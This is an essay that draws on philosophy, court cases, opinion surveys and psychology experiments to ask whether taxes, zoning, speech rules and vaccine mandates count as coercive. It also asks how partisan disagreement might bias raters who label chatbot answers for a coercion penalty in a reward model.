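Hardly anyone disputes that taxes are backed by force, since tax authorities can seize wages and have evaders prosecuted. Robert Nozick went further in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), calling the taxation of earnings from labour "on a par with forced labor". If a carpenter works 40 hours a week and pays a quarter of her wages in tax, she spends ten of those hours earning money for purposes that other people chose. Nozick saw little difference between taking her pay for those hours and ordering her to work them for nothing.

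An obvious reply is that the carpenter, unlike a forced labourer, can choose to work less. Nozick answered by comparing someone who likes films with someone who likes sunsets. The film lover has to earn the price of a ticket and pays tax on those earnings, while sunsets are free, so the sunset lover owes no extra tax. Nozick asked why the state may take part of what the film lover earns from extra work if it may not make the sunset lover do extra work for the needy. This is a decent argument that income taxes treat people with different tastes unequally, but a weaker one that they are forced labour, since the film lover can still skip the film and the extra work.

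Nozick also assumes that the carpenter is entitled to all 40 hours' pay before the state takes its share. Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel, philosophers at New York University, rejected that assumption in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002). They argue, roughly, that the carpenter's wage depends on a market, and the market depends on a tax-funded government that enforces contracts, issues money and keeps the peace. Her pre-tax pay is therefore not what she would have without taxes, since she might then have very little. Her property rights come from the whole legal system, including its taxes, so people should ask whether that whole system is just. Saying that the tax takes her money doesn't settle the question, because how much of the money is hers is part of the dispute.

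Murphy and Nagel are persuasive about the payslip, but their conclusion about rights needs more support. The carpenter also couldn't earn her wage without sawmills, but that doesn't give the sawmills a claim on it beyond the price of the timber. And people may need a government to protect something that is theirs whether or not the government says so. Most people think they have a right not to be beaten even in a country that permits beatings, and a follower of John Locke thinks people have the same kind of right to what their labour produces. So the dispute over taxes depends on whether people have a moral claim to their earnings that exists before the law does.

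The American law professor Hale (1923) had questioned the neutral baseline much earlier, in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*. The paper reviewed a book by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to prevent private compulsion but otherwise leave most of the economy alone. Hale argued that this was impossible, because the government compels people whenever it protects property.

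Hale starts with a bag of peanuts that costs five cents. The law forbids taking the bag without paying, even if the taker uses no violence. The five cents buy the owner's permission, which lifts the prohibition. Hale then considers a man with no money. No law forbids him to eat, but property law forbids him to eat food that belongs to someone else, to grow food on other people's land, or to make goods with other people's machines. Since he has to eat, the law in effect makes him work for an employer under threat of starvation.

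Hale concludes that paying a factory owner for goods is as compulsory as paying the government's tax on tobacco. The customer can avoid either payment by going without the product. In his view, whether the owner provides something in return affects only whether the income is justified, not whether the owner collects it by coercion. He thinks moving control of a factory from its owner to public officials or a union would change who exercises legal constraint but not the total amount of it. A supporter of taxes can use this to argue that the market already depends on force, so a tax doesn't introduce it.

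Hale insisted that calling something coercive does not condemn it. He also noticed that people demand special justification only for what they call coercive, and he thought this distorted their judgment of social questions. A coercion penalty could build the same distortion into a reward model. If raters label a wealth tax as coercive and the prosecution of trespassers as ordinary law enforcement, the chatbot loses points for recommending the tax but not for recommending the prosecutions, even though both ultimately rely on the police.

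Mises Daily offers a partial libertarian reply, arguing that physical violence differs in kind from peaceful pressure such as a spouse's nagging. That doesn't answer Hale on property, since a shopkeeper can call the police. But Hale also counts a worker's threat to quit as coercion, and there the libertarian objection seems right, at least for anyone who wants the word to refer only to something unusual. Hale thought that nearly all incomes result from private coercion. If raters agreed with him and gave every economic proposal the same high coercion score, the penalty would lower every draft's overall score by the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

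Bleeding Heart Libertarian reports in *Are Markets Coercive?* that progressive legal scholars and "post-liberal" conservatives such as Sohrab Ahmari now both use Hale's essay to indict capitalism. The essay supports their case less than they want, because Hale says that neither Carver's system nor communism is freer than the other, if freedom means less coercion by other people.

### Zoning

A tax is a demand on the person who pays it, but a zoning ordinance affects several groups who want incompatible things. In 1922 the village of Euclid, outside Cleveland, divided its land into districts for houses, apartments, shops and industry. The Ambler Realty Company owned 68 acres there and hoped to sell them for factories. The company said land worth about $10,000 an acre for industry would be worth about $2,500 if limited to houses. In *Euclid v. Ambler* (1926) the Supreme Court upheld the ordinance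 by six votes to three.

Ambler's case illustrates the argument that zoning is coercive. The company had bought the land and injured nobody, yet the village was threatening to punish it for an ordinary use of its own property. The restriction cut the land's value by up to three-quarters, without compensation. Justice George Sutherland replied for the majority that owners have never been free to use land in ways that harm their neighbours. He compared a nuisance to a pig in the parlour instead of the barnyard, meaning that something harmless in one place can be harmful in another. On this view, owners knew in advance from the ordinance which uses were allowed where, and each owner who gave up the right to build a factory was protected from other owners' factories.

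This works well for a smelter. But Sutherland also called the apartment house in a neighbourhood of detached homes "a mere parasite", because it takes advantage of open space that its neighbours have preserved. Apartments may bring shade and traffic, but those harms are much milder than poisonous smoke. People who think ownership includes the right to build anything short of a serious nuisance will see a ban on apartments as coercion, while those who think owners hold land subject to the community's plans will see it as a term of ownership.

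With zoning, it is hard to say who has not consented. Ambler owned its land before the ordinance existed and objected to it. A person who buys the same land afterwards knows about the restriction and probably pays less because of it, so she has arguably accepted it. The neighbours mostly support the ordinance. If the village repealed it and a factory went up next door, they would not have consented to that either, but nobody would have threatened them, so their complaint would be about harm rather than coercion.

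Zoning also affects people who never appear in the paperwork, such as a nurse who works in Euclid and would rent an apartment there if anyone could build one. She lives elsewhere, so she had no vote on the ordinance. Nobody has threatened her, so by Nozick's conditions nobody has coerced her, even though she may lose more than the landowner does. The trial judge, David Westenhaver, recognized this problem when he struck down the ordinance, writing that it would sort the population by income. Sutherland allowed only that the wider public interest might in some cases outweigh a village's.

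Suppose a town official asks a chatbot how to bring down rents, and it recommends allowing apartments on every residential lot. A rater thinking of landowners and the nurse will say that this removes coercion. A rater thinking of homeowners, who bought their houses expecting the street to stay as it was, may say that the town is forcing density on people who never agreed to it. Both would be answering the question, but about different people. Private agreements avoid some of this difficulty. Houston has no conventional zoning, but many of its neighbourhoods have deed restrictions that limit what owners can build. The first buyers accepted those restrictions voluntarily, but the nurse didn't, and courts will enforce them against later owners.

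### Speech rules

"Speech rules" can mean laws that punish speakers, officials pressuring private companies, or companies removing posts on their own initiative. These involve quite different kinds of pressure.

A law that punishes speech is backed by force. Few people object when the speech is blackmail or fraud, because the speaker is already coercing or deceiving someone. The harder cases involve speech that causes harm through what listeners come to believe or feel. Germany criminalizes Holocaust denial, while the First Amendment protects it in the United States. A defender of the German law can argue that such speech intimidates people and drives them out of public life, so the ban protects their freedom. An opponent will say that listeners remain free to answer or walk away, and that only the speaker faces arrest. They disagree about whether the effects of words on an audience can count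 as an injury inflicted by the speaker.

Officials can also silence people without passing a law, by pressuring the companies that speakers depend on. In such cases, American courts distinguish persuasion from coercion. As Masnick and Gellis explain in *jawboning*, an official may try to persuade a company to take something down, but coercing it violates the First Amendment.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association sued Maria Vullo, formerly New York's chief financial regulator. It alleged that she had offered to be lenient with the insurer Lloyd's over unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Techdirt's *Unanimous SCOTUS To States* (2024) reported that all nine justices sided with the NRA, but they decided only whether its allegations, if true, would violate the First Amendment.

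The proposal the NRA described looks like an offer, since leniency is better than punishment. The Court said it made no difference whether it was called a threat or an inducement. Its test was whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as conveying a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. This test doesn't require the threat to succeed, so it suits labelling advice better than Nozick's list does.

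The same question came up in *Murthy v. Missouri*, also in 2024. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals accused the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to remove posts about Covid-19, the 2020 election and Hunter Biden's laptop. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown a close enough link between the officials' conduct and an injury that a court could remedy. The majority therefore did not decide whether the pressure was coercive. Alito, writing for the three dissenters, thought it was.

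The case ended in March 2026 with a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden consent decree* calls the ban on coercing social media companies permanent, but Particle News' *Judge approves 10 year decree curbing federal pressure on social media* reports that it lasts ten years, binds three federal health and security agencies, and protects only the plaintiffs' accounts. The agencies can still tell a platform that a post is wrong, as long as they don't attach a threat.

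The *Murthy v. Missouri* consent decree does not prove that the Biden administration coerced anyone. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, notes that it is a negotiated settlement with no judicial finding of censorship. The Trump administration, which had little sympathy for the accused officials, negotiated it for the government. According to the Missouri Attorney General's *Consent Decree*, one of the original plaintiffs, Jayanta Bhattacharya, had left the case because he became director of the National Institutes of Health, a defendant.

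A few weeks later, a U.S. district court applied the *Vullo* decision to the Trump administration. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group that tracked immigration agents around Chicago, and a small company made an app called Eyes Up for a similar purpose. Facebook removed the group and Apple removed the app after the attorney general, Pam Bondi, and the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, intervened. Judge Jorge Alonso found that the two officials had "demanded, rather than requested" the removals, according to TechYes' *Trump administration violated first amendment ice tracking* (2026). He conceded that their public statements might not be direct threats of prosecution, but called them "intimations of a threat", the Miami Herald reported. The court's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* bars both formal and informal pressure.

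These cases give some reason to hope that raters with different politics can agree on labels for coercion. The officials came from both parties, and so did the people they were trying to silence, but the question in each case was whether an official had threatened a company. The national legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union represented the NRA, which the law professor Eugene Volokh called "a nice left-right alliance" in Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a bill against such pressure in June 2026. But these lawyers and legislators had a legal test that courts have refined since 1963. Raters with a minute for each answer and no such test may do much worse.

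*The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the injunction in the Chicago case doesn't require Facebook or Apple to restore anything, which remains their editorial choice. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), most of the justices agreed that a platform's decisions about which posts to show in a feed can themselves be protected speech. On that view, a platform that deletes a post isn't coercing the author any more than a newspaper that rejects a letter, but a law that made the platform carry the post would be coercing the platform.

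The best argument on the other side borrows from Mill and Hale. Mill compared losing a livelihood to prison, and someone who sells only through Instagram could make the same comparison about losing an account. Hale would add that the platform's power to exclude people is a property right that the government enforces. The two sides disagree about whether a private owner who controls most of what people need can coerce them just by refusing to deal with them. The same question divides people over employers and workers, so those who say that an underpaid worker can always find another job, or who cite Hale against employers, should be ready to apply the same reasoning to platforms and banned users.

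### The four policies under three definitions

The table shows whether one concrete measure for each policy is coercive under three definitions. The speech measure is a law because laws are the speech rules most clearly backed by force.

| Measure | Backed by force or penalty | Violates a right | Leaves no reasonable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barring unvaccinated children from school | disputed | disputed | disputed |
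| Taxing wages | yes | disputed | disputed |
| Banning apartment buildings | yes for the owner, disputed for the would-be resident | disputed | no for the owner, disputed for the would-be resident |
| Fining people for false posts about an election | yes | disputed | disputed |

Barring an unvaccinated child from school is a penalty if the baseline is that every child has a free place. If a place is instead a benefit that the state provides on certain conditions, the state is only declining to provide it. Calling it a penalty is more convincing because the family can't go without schooling and must educate the child elsewhere. Under a ban on apartments, nobody threatens a nurse who would like to live in one. But if a landlord illegally divided a house and rented her a room, the town could force her to leave.

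If coercion means violating someone's rights, then whether a school vaccine mandate is coercive depends on whether an unvaccinated child wrongs classmates by exposing them to risk. Whether a tax is coercive depends on whether people have a claim to their earnings before the law assigns them one. A zoning ban on apartments could violate the owner's right to build or a would-be resident's right to live where someone is willing to house her, and a rater could believe in either right without the other. A fine for false election posts would be hard to defend in an American court. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, and under the lead opinion, falsehood alone is not enough to remove First Amendment protection. But that decision settles only what American law protects, so a rater who thinks voters have a right to honest elections could still see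 the fine as protecting a right.

**No reasonable alternative.** The answers in this column depend heavily on people's circumstances. Childs found remote lessons for his son and could pay for them, but a single parent who works shifts may have no way to keep a child at home. A well-paid lawyer can respond to a wage tax by working fewer hours, but a cleaner who needs every hour's pay to cover the rent can't. The landowner who may not build apartments can build houses or sell the land. The nurse can rent in the next town, unless it has the same ordinance. If every nearby town has one, she has nowhere nearby to live, even though each ban on its own would leave her free to live in another town.

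Someone facing a fine for false posts can avoid it by keeping quiet. That is easy for a person who posts as a joke that officials stole an election, but much harder for one who believes it and thinks they have a duty to say so. A rater who is sure the story is false will probably consider silence a reasonable alternative, while one who suspects it is true will not.

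## How far do people divide by party and culture?

People could disagree about vaccine mandates, taxes, zoning and speech rules without disagreeing by party. Zoning might divide homeowners from renters, and hiring equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats as raters would not balance those two groups. Opinion surveys can show where the parties differ, but they mostly measure whether people support a policy, and sometimes whether people think it limits freedom or violates rights. Neither measure shows whether people consider the policy coercive. Two drivers can both support a seat-belt law and agree that it limits their freedom, yet one may call it coercive while the other thinks that word is far too strong.

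### Support for ordinary rules

Ipsos' *On COVID-19 vaccine, mask requirements, Americans prioritize common good over personal liberty* (2021) reports a survey that asked 1,088 American adults on 17 and 18 August 2021 how much they supported or opposed a long list of rules. The table covers some of these rules and gives the share of each party who strongly or somewhat supported each one.

| Rule | Republicans | Democrats |
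|---|---|---|
| State and local mask requirements | 40% | 85% |
| Employers requiring the Covid vaccine | 42% | 80% |
| Government ID to vote | 92% | 72% |
| Draft registration for young men | 56% | 43% |
| Childhood vaccines for school | 77% | 88% |
| Seat-belt laws | 84% | 91% |
| Paying into Social Security and Medicare | 77% | 78% |
| Zoning limits on construction in residential neighbourhoods | 79% | 79% |

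People who break any of these rules face a penalty or a refusal, and neither party was consistently more willing to accept that. Republicans were more supportive of voter ID and draft registration, while Democrats were more supportive of mask and vaccine rules. The parties differed by more than 20 points only on the two Covid rules. The sample included just 350 Republicans, so a difference of about five points could be chance.

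The parties look further apart on general principles. In the same survey, 46% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats ranked personal liberty above the common good even if other people get hurt. Gallup's *Biden's Challenge on Vaccine Mandates* reports that 74% of Republicans thought the government was trying to do too many things that should be left to individuals. Yet large majorities of Republicans supported seat-belt laws, zoning and compulsory Social Security payments. A developer who guessed raters' labels from their ideology would probably overestimate their disagreement about ordinary laws.

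### Covid rules and rights

The survey question closest to coercion comes from September 2021, days after President Biden announced that large employers would have to require vaccination or weekly tests. Morning Consult's *White House’s COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates* (2021), which surveyed 2,200 adults, found that 67% of Democrats thought vaccination requirements protected Americans' rights, while 66% of Republicans thought they violated them. Townhall's *How Divided Is America on Biden’s Vaccine Mandates?* reports that 24% of Republicans in the same poll thought mandates protected rights.

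These answers suggest that raters would have divided sharply by party if coercion had been defined in terms of rights. They don't show how raters would have answered if a developer had asked only about force and penalties. The question also treats protecting and violating rights as opposites, but a hospital's mandate might protect a patient's right to safe care and violate a nurse's right to refuse an injection.

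Ipsos asked about freedom directly, but its question combined freedom with approval of mask rules. Respondents chose between saying that personal liberty matters more and mask requirements infringe on it, and saying that the common good matters more and masks are a matter of health and safety. Among Republicans, 51% chose the first statement, compared with 12% of Democrats. Someone who thought mask rules infringed on liberty but were worth it, which was roughly Justice Harlan's view of compulsory vaccination in 1905, had to choose the second. The survey therefore can't show how many of the 88% of Democrats who chose the second statement held that view.

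Sixty-one percent of Democrats surveyed agreed that people have a right not to get the vaccine, and 78% said that individuals can be required to get it unless they have a medical or religious exemption. Those shares add up to 139%, so at least 39% agreed with both. They may have meant that nobody should be physically forced to get the vaccine, but that people can lose some privileges for refusing it. If so, a rater asked whether a mandate violates a right would need to know which right the question refers to.

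### Naming the penalty

Small changes in how polls described Biden's employer rule made little difference to overall support. Gallup compared four polls, some of which mentioned the federal government or the option of weekly testing, and found support between 53% and 60% in all of them. Asking about the consequences of refusing made a much larger difference. In the August Ipsos survey, 80% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans supported businesses requiring the vaccine, but only 49% and 24% supported unvaccinated people losing their jobs. The gap between the parties narrowed from 38 points to 25.

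In a survey that December, the party gap seems to almost vanish from one question to another. Ipsos (2021) asked 993 adults about "your employer requiring all employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19" and about making it illegal for companies to deny service or employment to unvaccinated people. Axios, which commissioned the poll with Ipsos, reported that 78% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans supported the employer's requirement. But 46% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans supported the ban. The gap shrank from 48 points to 9, and Republicans were the more supportive party on the second question.

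The two questions concern different policies, so a change of wording doesn't explain this. Ipsos also put the first only to people with jobs and the second to everyone. A law that forbids companies to turn people away restricts those companies, which gives a Republican who dislikes regulation a reason to oppose it. Chris Jackson of Ipsos told Axios that, on penalties, opinion "gets real squishy real fast". If Democrats with jobs answered the second question as other Democrats did, at least about a quarter of them wanted their employer to require the vaccine and also wanted to outlaw firing people who refused it.

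A chatbot can describe the same policy in either way. "Require staff to be vaccinated" and "dismiss staff who refuse" may be the same advice. But if raters respond as these respondents did, they will judge the second wording more harshly, and Democrats' labels will shift at least as much as Republicans'.

Axios found that education divided people more than party did on the December ban. Among people with a high school degree or less, 58% supported it, compared with 44% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. If most of a project's raters are college graduates, a developer could balance them perfectly by party and still miss this difference.

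### School requirements after the pandemic

The 2021 surveys are now mainly of historical interest, but childhood vaccines have since become more partisan. For the Pew Research Center report *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pula (2025) surveyed 5,111 adults in October 2025 about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Respondents could say that healthy children should be required to be vaccinated to attend public school because of the potential risk to others, or that parents should be able to refuse even if that creates health risks for others. The share of Republicans who chose the requirement fell from 79% in 2019 to 52% in 2025, when 47% chose to let parents decide. Among Democrats, 86% chose the requirement in both years.

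Other surveys find more Republican support, depending on the question. CIDRAP's *4 in 5 Americans support childhood vaccine requirements, poll finds* describes a March 2025 poll of 2,509 adults by Harvard's school of public health and the de Beaumont Foundation. KSL's *Do Americans favor mandatory school vaccines?* reports on the American Family Survey.

| Source | What respondents chose between | Republicans for a requirement | Democrats for a requirement |
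|---|---|---|---|
| Yam and colleagues | MMR required because of risk to others, or parents decide despite that risk | 52% | 86% |
| KSL | Required as a public health issue, personal choice, or don't know | 54% | 86% |
| CIDRAP | Agree or disagree that parents should have to vaccinate children for school | 68% | 90% |

The agree-or-disagree question gave the highest support in both parties, perhaps because people tend to agree with statements a pollster reads out and because it didn't mention parents' choice as an alternative. Allowing exceptions may also raise support. KFF's *Most Parents Nationally and in Florida Want Schools to Require Vaccines* found that 81% of parents, including three-quarters of Republican parents, supported requirements for measles and polio vaccines with some medical or religious exceptions. A February 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, republished in part by the University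 of Nebraska Medical Center, found that 74% of all respondents supported a government requirement.

Republicans are therefore divided among themselves on school mandates, and not only over whether the vaccine works. Yam and colleagues found that 78% of Republicans think the MMR vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks, so at least 26% of Republicans think this and still did not choose the requirement. In the Harvard poll, opponents of mandates cited parental choice more often than safety. They seem to object to the compulsion, which is some evidence that they would call it coercive, though the pollsters didn't ask.

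The latest figures are harder to use because they measure how important people think vaccination is, and a parent can think a vaccine extremely important and still object to a school requiring it. Brenan (2026), in *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up*, reported in November that attitudes to childhood vaccination remain less favourable than in earlier decades, especially among Republicans. Walker (2026) reported in *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, but Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers* that 72% of Gallup's respondents called it extremely or very important for parents to vaccinate their children, up from 69% two years before.

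### Taxes and the party in power

Ordinary Republicans and Democrats differ less on taxes than their politicians do, at least at the moment. Gallup's *Americans' Tax Views Remain Negative* (2026) found in March that 60% of Republicans, 49% of Democrats and 64% of independents thought their taxes were too high. 57% of Republicans, 52% of Democrats and 39% of independents said the income tax they had to pay was fair.

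From 2023 to 2025, about a third of Republicans called their taxes fair, compared with more than six in ten Democrats. Gallup attributes these answers to views of Biden-era policies and notes that the parties' tax views usually move closer together under Republican presidents. Tax law changes in 2025 mostly extended existing cuts, so they alone can hardly explain why Republicans grew more content with their taxes and Democrats less.

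None of this measures whether people think taxation is coercive. Someone can think her taxes are too high and still accept that the government is entitled to collect them, while a follower of Nozick would object even to a low tax. But if coercion labels follow the same pattern as views about fairness, a reward model trained on labels from 2024 would reflect a party gap that had largely closed by the time anyone used the model. In *The public wants the government to protect them from themselves*, the political scientist Clareta Treger found something similar in American attitudes to paternalistic policies. Democrats and Republicans gave most of these policies similar support when a politician of their own party proposed them, and much less when a politician of the other party did.

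The views of Treger's respondents also depended on the topic. They preferred taxes and bans to gentler nudges for improving diets and reducing smoking, but they rejected compulsory retirement saving and limits on pornography and euthanasia. Their opposition to compulsory saving is surprising given the Ipsos survey, where more than three-quarters of each party supported mandatory payments into Social Security, which also makes people provide for old age. One plausible reason is that Americans have paid into Social Security since the 1930s and now treat it as their baseline.

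### Speech rules

The parties have also moved apart on speech rules. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the government should restrict false information online even if this limits people's freedom to publish or see information. In 2018, about four in ten people in each party said yes. By 2023, seven in ten Democrats said yes, while Republicans remained at about four in ten. This question is more useful than most because its wording includes the loss of freedom, so people who said yes were accepting a restriction rather than denying that there was one.

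The change came after Biden replaced Trump, which fits the idea that people worry less about government power when their own party holds it. But the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 also fell between the two surveys, and either could have made Democrats more worried about false information. The figures stop before Trump officials began pressing Apple and Facebook to remove tools for tracking immigration agents. They also concern government restrictions in general, and someone who supports a published law against false information might well object to a regulator's private threat. To find out whether the parties have switched positions on such threats, pollsters would have to describe the same threat under both administrations.

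### Zoning and abortion

Zoning is the weakest case for a partisan split among the four policies, since similar shares of Republicans (12%) and Democrats (10%) opposed it in the Ipsos survey. But Ipsos didn't ask separately about keeping out a smelter and keeping out a block of flats, so the survey can't show whether disagreement about flats runs within each party, between people who own houses and people who are looking for one.

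A developer also needs policies that the left is more likely to call coercive, such as abortion bans, or the labels will make it look as though only conservatives object to force. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 85% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases, a gap about as wide as the one over masks. With both abortion bans and vaccine mandates, the state uses penalties to affect what happens inside a person's body and justifies this as protecting someone else. Treger lists anti-abortion laws among policies that protect people from themselves, but many supporters would reject that description, because they want to protect the foetus.

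Pew's question is about legality, so it also measures support. Many people who called mask rules an infringement of liberty would probably not say the same of an abortion ban, while many who defended mask rules probably would. If the same raters judged both policies, a developer could see whether they applied the same idea of coercion to each.

### What counts as "political violence"?

A survey about a different term, "political violence," gives a better idea of what might happen when raters classify cases. In Good Authority's *Democrats and Republicans disagree on what political violence even is* (2026), Miles Kendrick and Brian Schaffner of Tufts University describe a YouGov survey in which they asked 2,000 American adults in early April 2026 whether each of six actions was political violence.

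Among both Democrats and Republicans, 93% considered physically assaulting a politician or government official to be political violence. For armed attacks against protesters or demonstrators, the share of Republicans was 68%, 27 points lower than that of Democrats. For using the military against civilians, it was 89% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans. All three acts involve direct force, so respondents were considering more than whether somebody might get hurt.

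The parties divided less over detaining or imprisoning people for political reasons. Republicans were 13 points less likely than Democrats to call it political violence, but a large majority of them still did. However, Republicans were more than twice as likely as Democrats to apply the term to protesters occupying public or private spaces. About six in ten Republicans also applied it to celebrating or praising the death of a public figure, compared with one in four Democrats. Kendrick and Schaffner connect this to the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, after which prominent Republicans accused the left of celebrating.

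Democrats were more likely to include force by the government in their definition, and Republicans were more likely to include things that protesters and critics do, so neither party's definition was broader overall. Kendrick and Schaffner suggest that Republicans may defer more to authority, or that they were excusing a government run by their own party. A survey taken under one president can't separate these explanations. Republicans' response to Biden's vaccine rules counts somewhat against the first, since deference to authority should have made them more accepting of a federal mandate.

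The survey resembles coercion labeling fairly closely. Respondents agreed about a plain assault, much as philosophers agree about the armed robber, and disagreed most about the state, which is the coercer in most policy advice. But the survey is only an analogy. "Violence" and "coercion" mean different things. A fine can be coercive without being violent, and an assassin may not be trying to make his victim do anything. The word "political" could also have caused some of the disagreement, because a respondent might consider a military operation violent but think its purpose was public order. And "using the military against civilians" doesn't specify what the civilians were doing. If a Democrat pictured soldiers facing peaceful marchers and a Republican pictured them stopping a riot, as may have happened, they were classifying different events. A chatbot's answer would usually give raters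 more context, which might reduce the gap.

### Outside the United States

AI companies recruit raters in many countries, and American party labels don't apply to raters in places such as Nairobi or Manila. *Mandate or Motivate?* (2025), a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, analysed 2022 survey data from 42,417 people in the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) on Covid booster policies. The survey used a conjoint design, in which people choose between packages of measures with varying features, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature attracts or repels them.

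Adding a fine made people about 9 percentage points less likely to choose a package. Adding a mandate made them between 0.5 and 1.4 points more likely to choose it, and adding a campaign based on social norms made them 5.6 points more likely. This fits the American results on penalties, since people in these countries avoided the fine rather than the requirement itself. People may have taken a mandate with no stated penalty as little more than firm advice. Attitudes to the stricter measures also depended on how much people trusted the vaccine. Asking raters in several countries about that trust may be more useful than asking which party they vote for, since parties differ so much from place to place.

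Governments also differed on vaccine mandates. Austria briefly had a general one, France and Germany limited theirs to certain occupations, and Spain and Denmark never imposed one. If people judge coercion against what is normal where they live, a Danish rater and an Austrian one could label the same answer differently even if they share the same ideology. The thesis can't confirm this because it measured which policies people chose, not which ones they called coercive.

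### Where the split is strong, weak or unmeasured

Surveys give strong evidence of a partisan split over support for Covid mandates and mask rules in 2021, support for legal abortion, and whether vaccine mandates violated rights. The parties now also differ on school vaccine requirements, although Republicans are almost evenly split among themselves. The evidence for a partisan split is weak on zoning in general and on payroll taxes, and on income tax it depends on who is president. None of these surveys measured whether people would call any of these policies coercive.

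That gap in the evidence could matter more than party. Suppose raters call a school mandate coercive exactly when they oppose it. By Pew's figures, 47% of Republican raters and 14% of Democratic raters would call it coercive, and a pool split evenly between the parties would give it a coercion score of about 0.31. In the example of the town official, with λ at 2, the chatbot would then recommend the mandate, and would narrowly do so even if every rater were a Republican. Now suppose raters call a mandate coercive whenever it carries a penalty. Nearly everyone in both parties would call this one coercive, the score would be close to 1, and the chatbot would recommend evening clinics.

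## Do people disagree about coercion or about the policy?

Two raters who give opposite labels to a school vaccine mandate may have different concepts of coercion, for instance if one counts any penalty and the other counts only violations of rights. They may also share a concept, or have no settled one, and differ only over whether they like the mandate, in which case the opponent calls it "coercive" just to express disapproval. Opinion surveys mostly measure support, so they can't distinguish these explanations. Psychologists can partly do so by keeping the pressure in a story or video the same and changing something else, such as whose cause it serves. If people's answers change, something other than the pressure is affecting them.

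Disagreement is cue-driven if it appears when people can see which side a policy serves, or who is behind it, and fades when they can't. It is principled if it comes from general views about force or government that people apply whichever side benefits. Cue-driven labels would mostly teach a reward model which policies each party likes, and the ordinary score, H, already reflects some of those preferences. Principled labels would add information about how people view force.

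### Moral judgment and the word "forced"

Phillips and Knobe (2009), in *Moral Judgments and Intuitions about Freedom*, adapted a story of Aristotle's for 52 people in a shopping mall in Durham, North Carolina. A captain in a storm realises that his ship will capsize unless he makes it lighter. Half the participants read that the only way to save it was to throw his wife's expensive cargo overboard, and the other half read that the only way was to throw his wife overboard. In both versions he does it and gets home safely. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the captain "was forced" to do it. The average was 4.6 for the cargo and 1.9 for the wife.

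A storm can't coerce anyone, so the second experiment, with 56 people, is more relevant. In its scenario, doctors at a hospital must follow the chief of surgery's orders, and the chief orders a doctor to give a patient a certain drug. In one version, the doctor dislikes the patient and knows the drug will cure her. In the other, the doctor likes her and knows it will kill her. The doctor obeys in both versions. Average agreement that the doctor "was forced" to prescribe the drug was 4.9 when it cured the patient and 2.9 when it killed her.

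Participants may have assumed that the order had less authority in the deadly version, since no hospital rule obliges a doctor to kill, in which case the pressure wasn't the same in both versions. This explanation doesn't apply to the storm, which produced the larger difference.

One of the two explanations psychologists have offered is motivated reasoning. A reader who wants to blame the doctor for the death would have to excuse her if she had been forced, so the reader denies that she was. On this account, people know what "forced" means but misapply the word to support a verdict they have already reached.

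Phillips and Knobe prefer an explanation based on alternatives. On their account, being forced means having no other option, and people treat an option as closed when it is too bad to take seriously. They hardly see keeping the cargo on a sinking ship as an option for the captain, but they do see keeping his wife on board as one. Moral judgment therefore affects which options seem open, and so whether the captain seems forced, without anyone distorting anything. In a third experiment, with 60 people, Phillips and Knobe asked directly whether the doctor "did not really have the option" of withholding the drug. Agreement averaged 5.5 when the drug cured the patient and 2.9 when it killed her.

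That result fits both explanations, since a reader determined to blame the doctor would also insist that she had options. A story with nobody to blame is a better test. Bernhard, LeBaron and Phillips (2021), in *It's not what you did, it's what you could have done*, described a contestant on a survival show who must leave behind one of three items before a month alone on an island. He leaves a ring. In one version the other items are an axe and a fishing pole, so any other choice would be foolish. In another, one of the other items is a stuffed animal, which he could have left just as sensibly. Foolish alternatives made people more inclined to say he had to leave the ring, much as immoral alternatives do in the other stories. A wish to blame can't explain that. But the story has no political stakes, so a wish to blame could still play a part when politics is involved.

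Several definitions of coercion require that the target has no reasonable or acceptable alternative, and people can't judge what is acceptable without values. If the explanation based on alternatives is right, a rater whose moral views influence a coercion label may be using the word competently, so telling that rater to be objective would accomplish little.

### Who is doing the forcing?

The wording of the question also matters. Young and Phillips (2011), in *The paradox of moral focus*, recruited 120 people online and gave them a version of the storm in which the captain orders a sailor to throw either cargo or passengers overboard. They asked some participants whether the captain forced the sailor and others whether the sailor was forced. When the sailor threw cargo, the two groups gave similar answers. When he threw passengers, people were more willing to say that the captain forced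 the sailor than that the sailor was forced, although one can hardly be true without the other.

Phillips and Young, in *Apparent Paradoxes in Moral Reasoning*, found the same thing in less exotic stories. In one, a commander repeatedly orders reluctant soldiers to torture captured rebels, and they eventually do. Participants agreed more that the commander forced the soldiers (5.54 out of 7) than that the soldiers were forced by the commander (4.53). In the other, a school bully named Ralph threatens to beat up Tim unless he tells the principal a lie that gets another boy expelled. Agreement was 5.62 for "Ralph the bully forced Tim to lie" but 4.08 for the sentence beginning "Tim was forced to lie". Agreement rose to 6.22 for a third wording that opened with Ralph but kept the passive verb ("It was by Ralph the bully that Tim was forced"), so the passive verb wasn't the cause. People seem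 to have considered what Tim could have done differently when the sentence drew attention to him, and blamed Ralph when it drew attention to Ralph.

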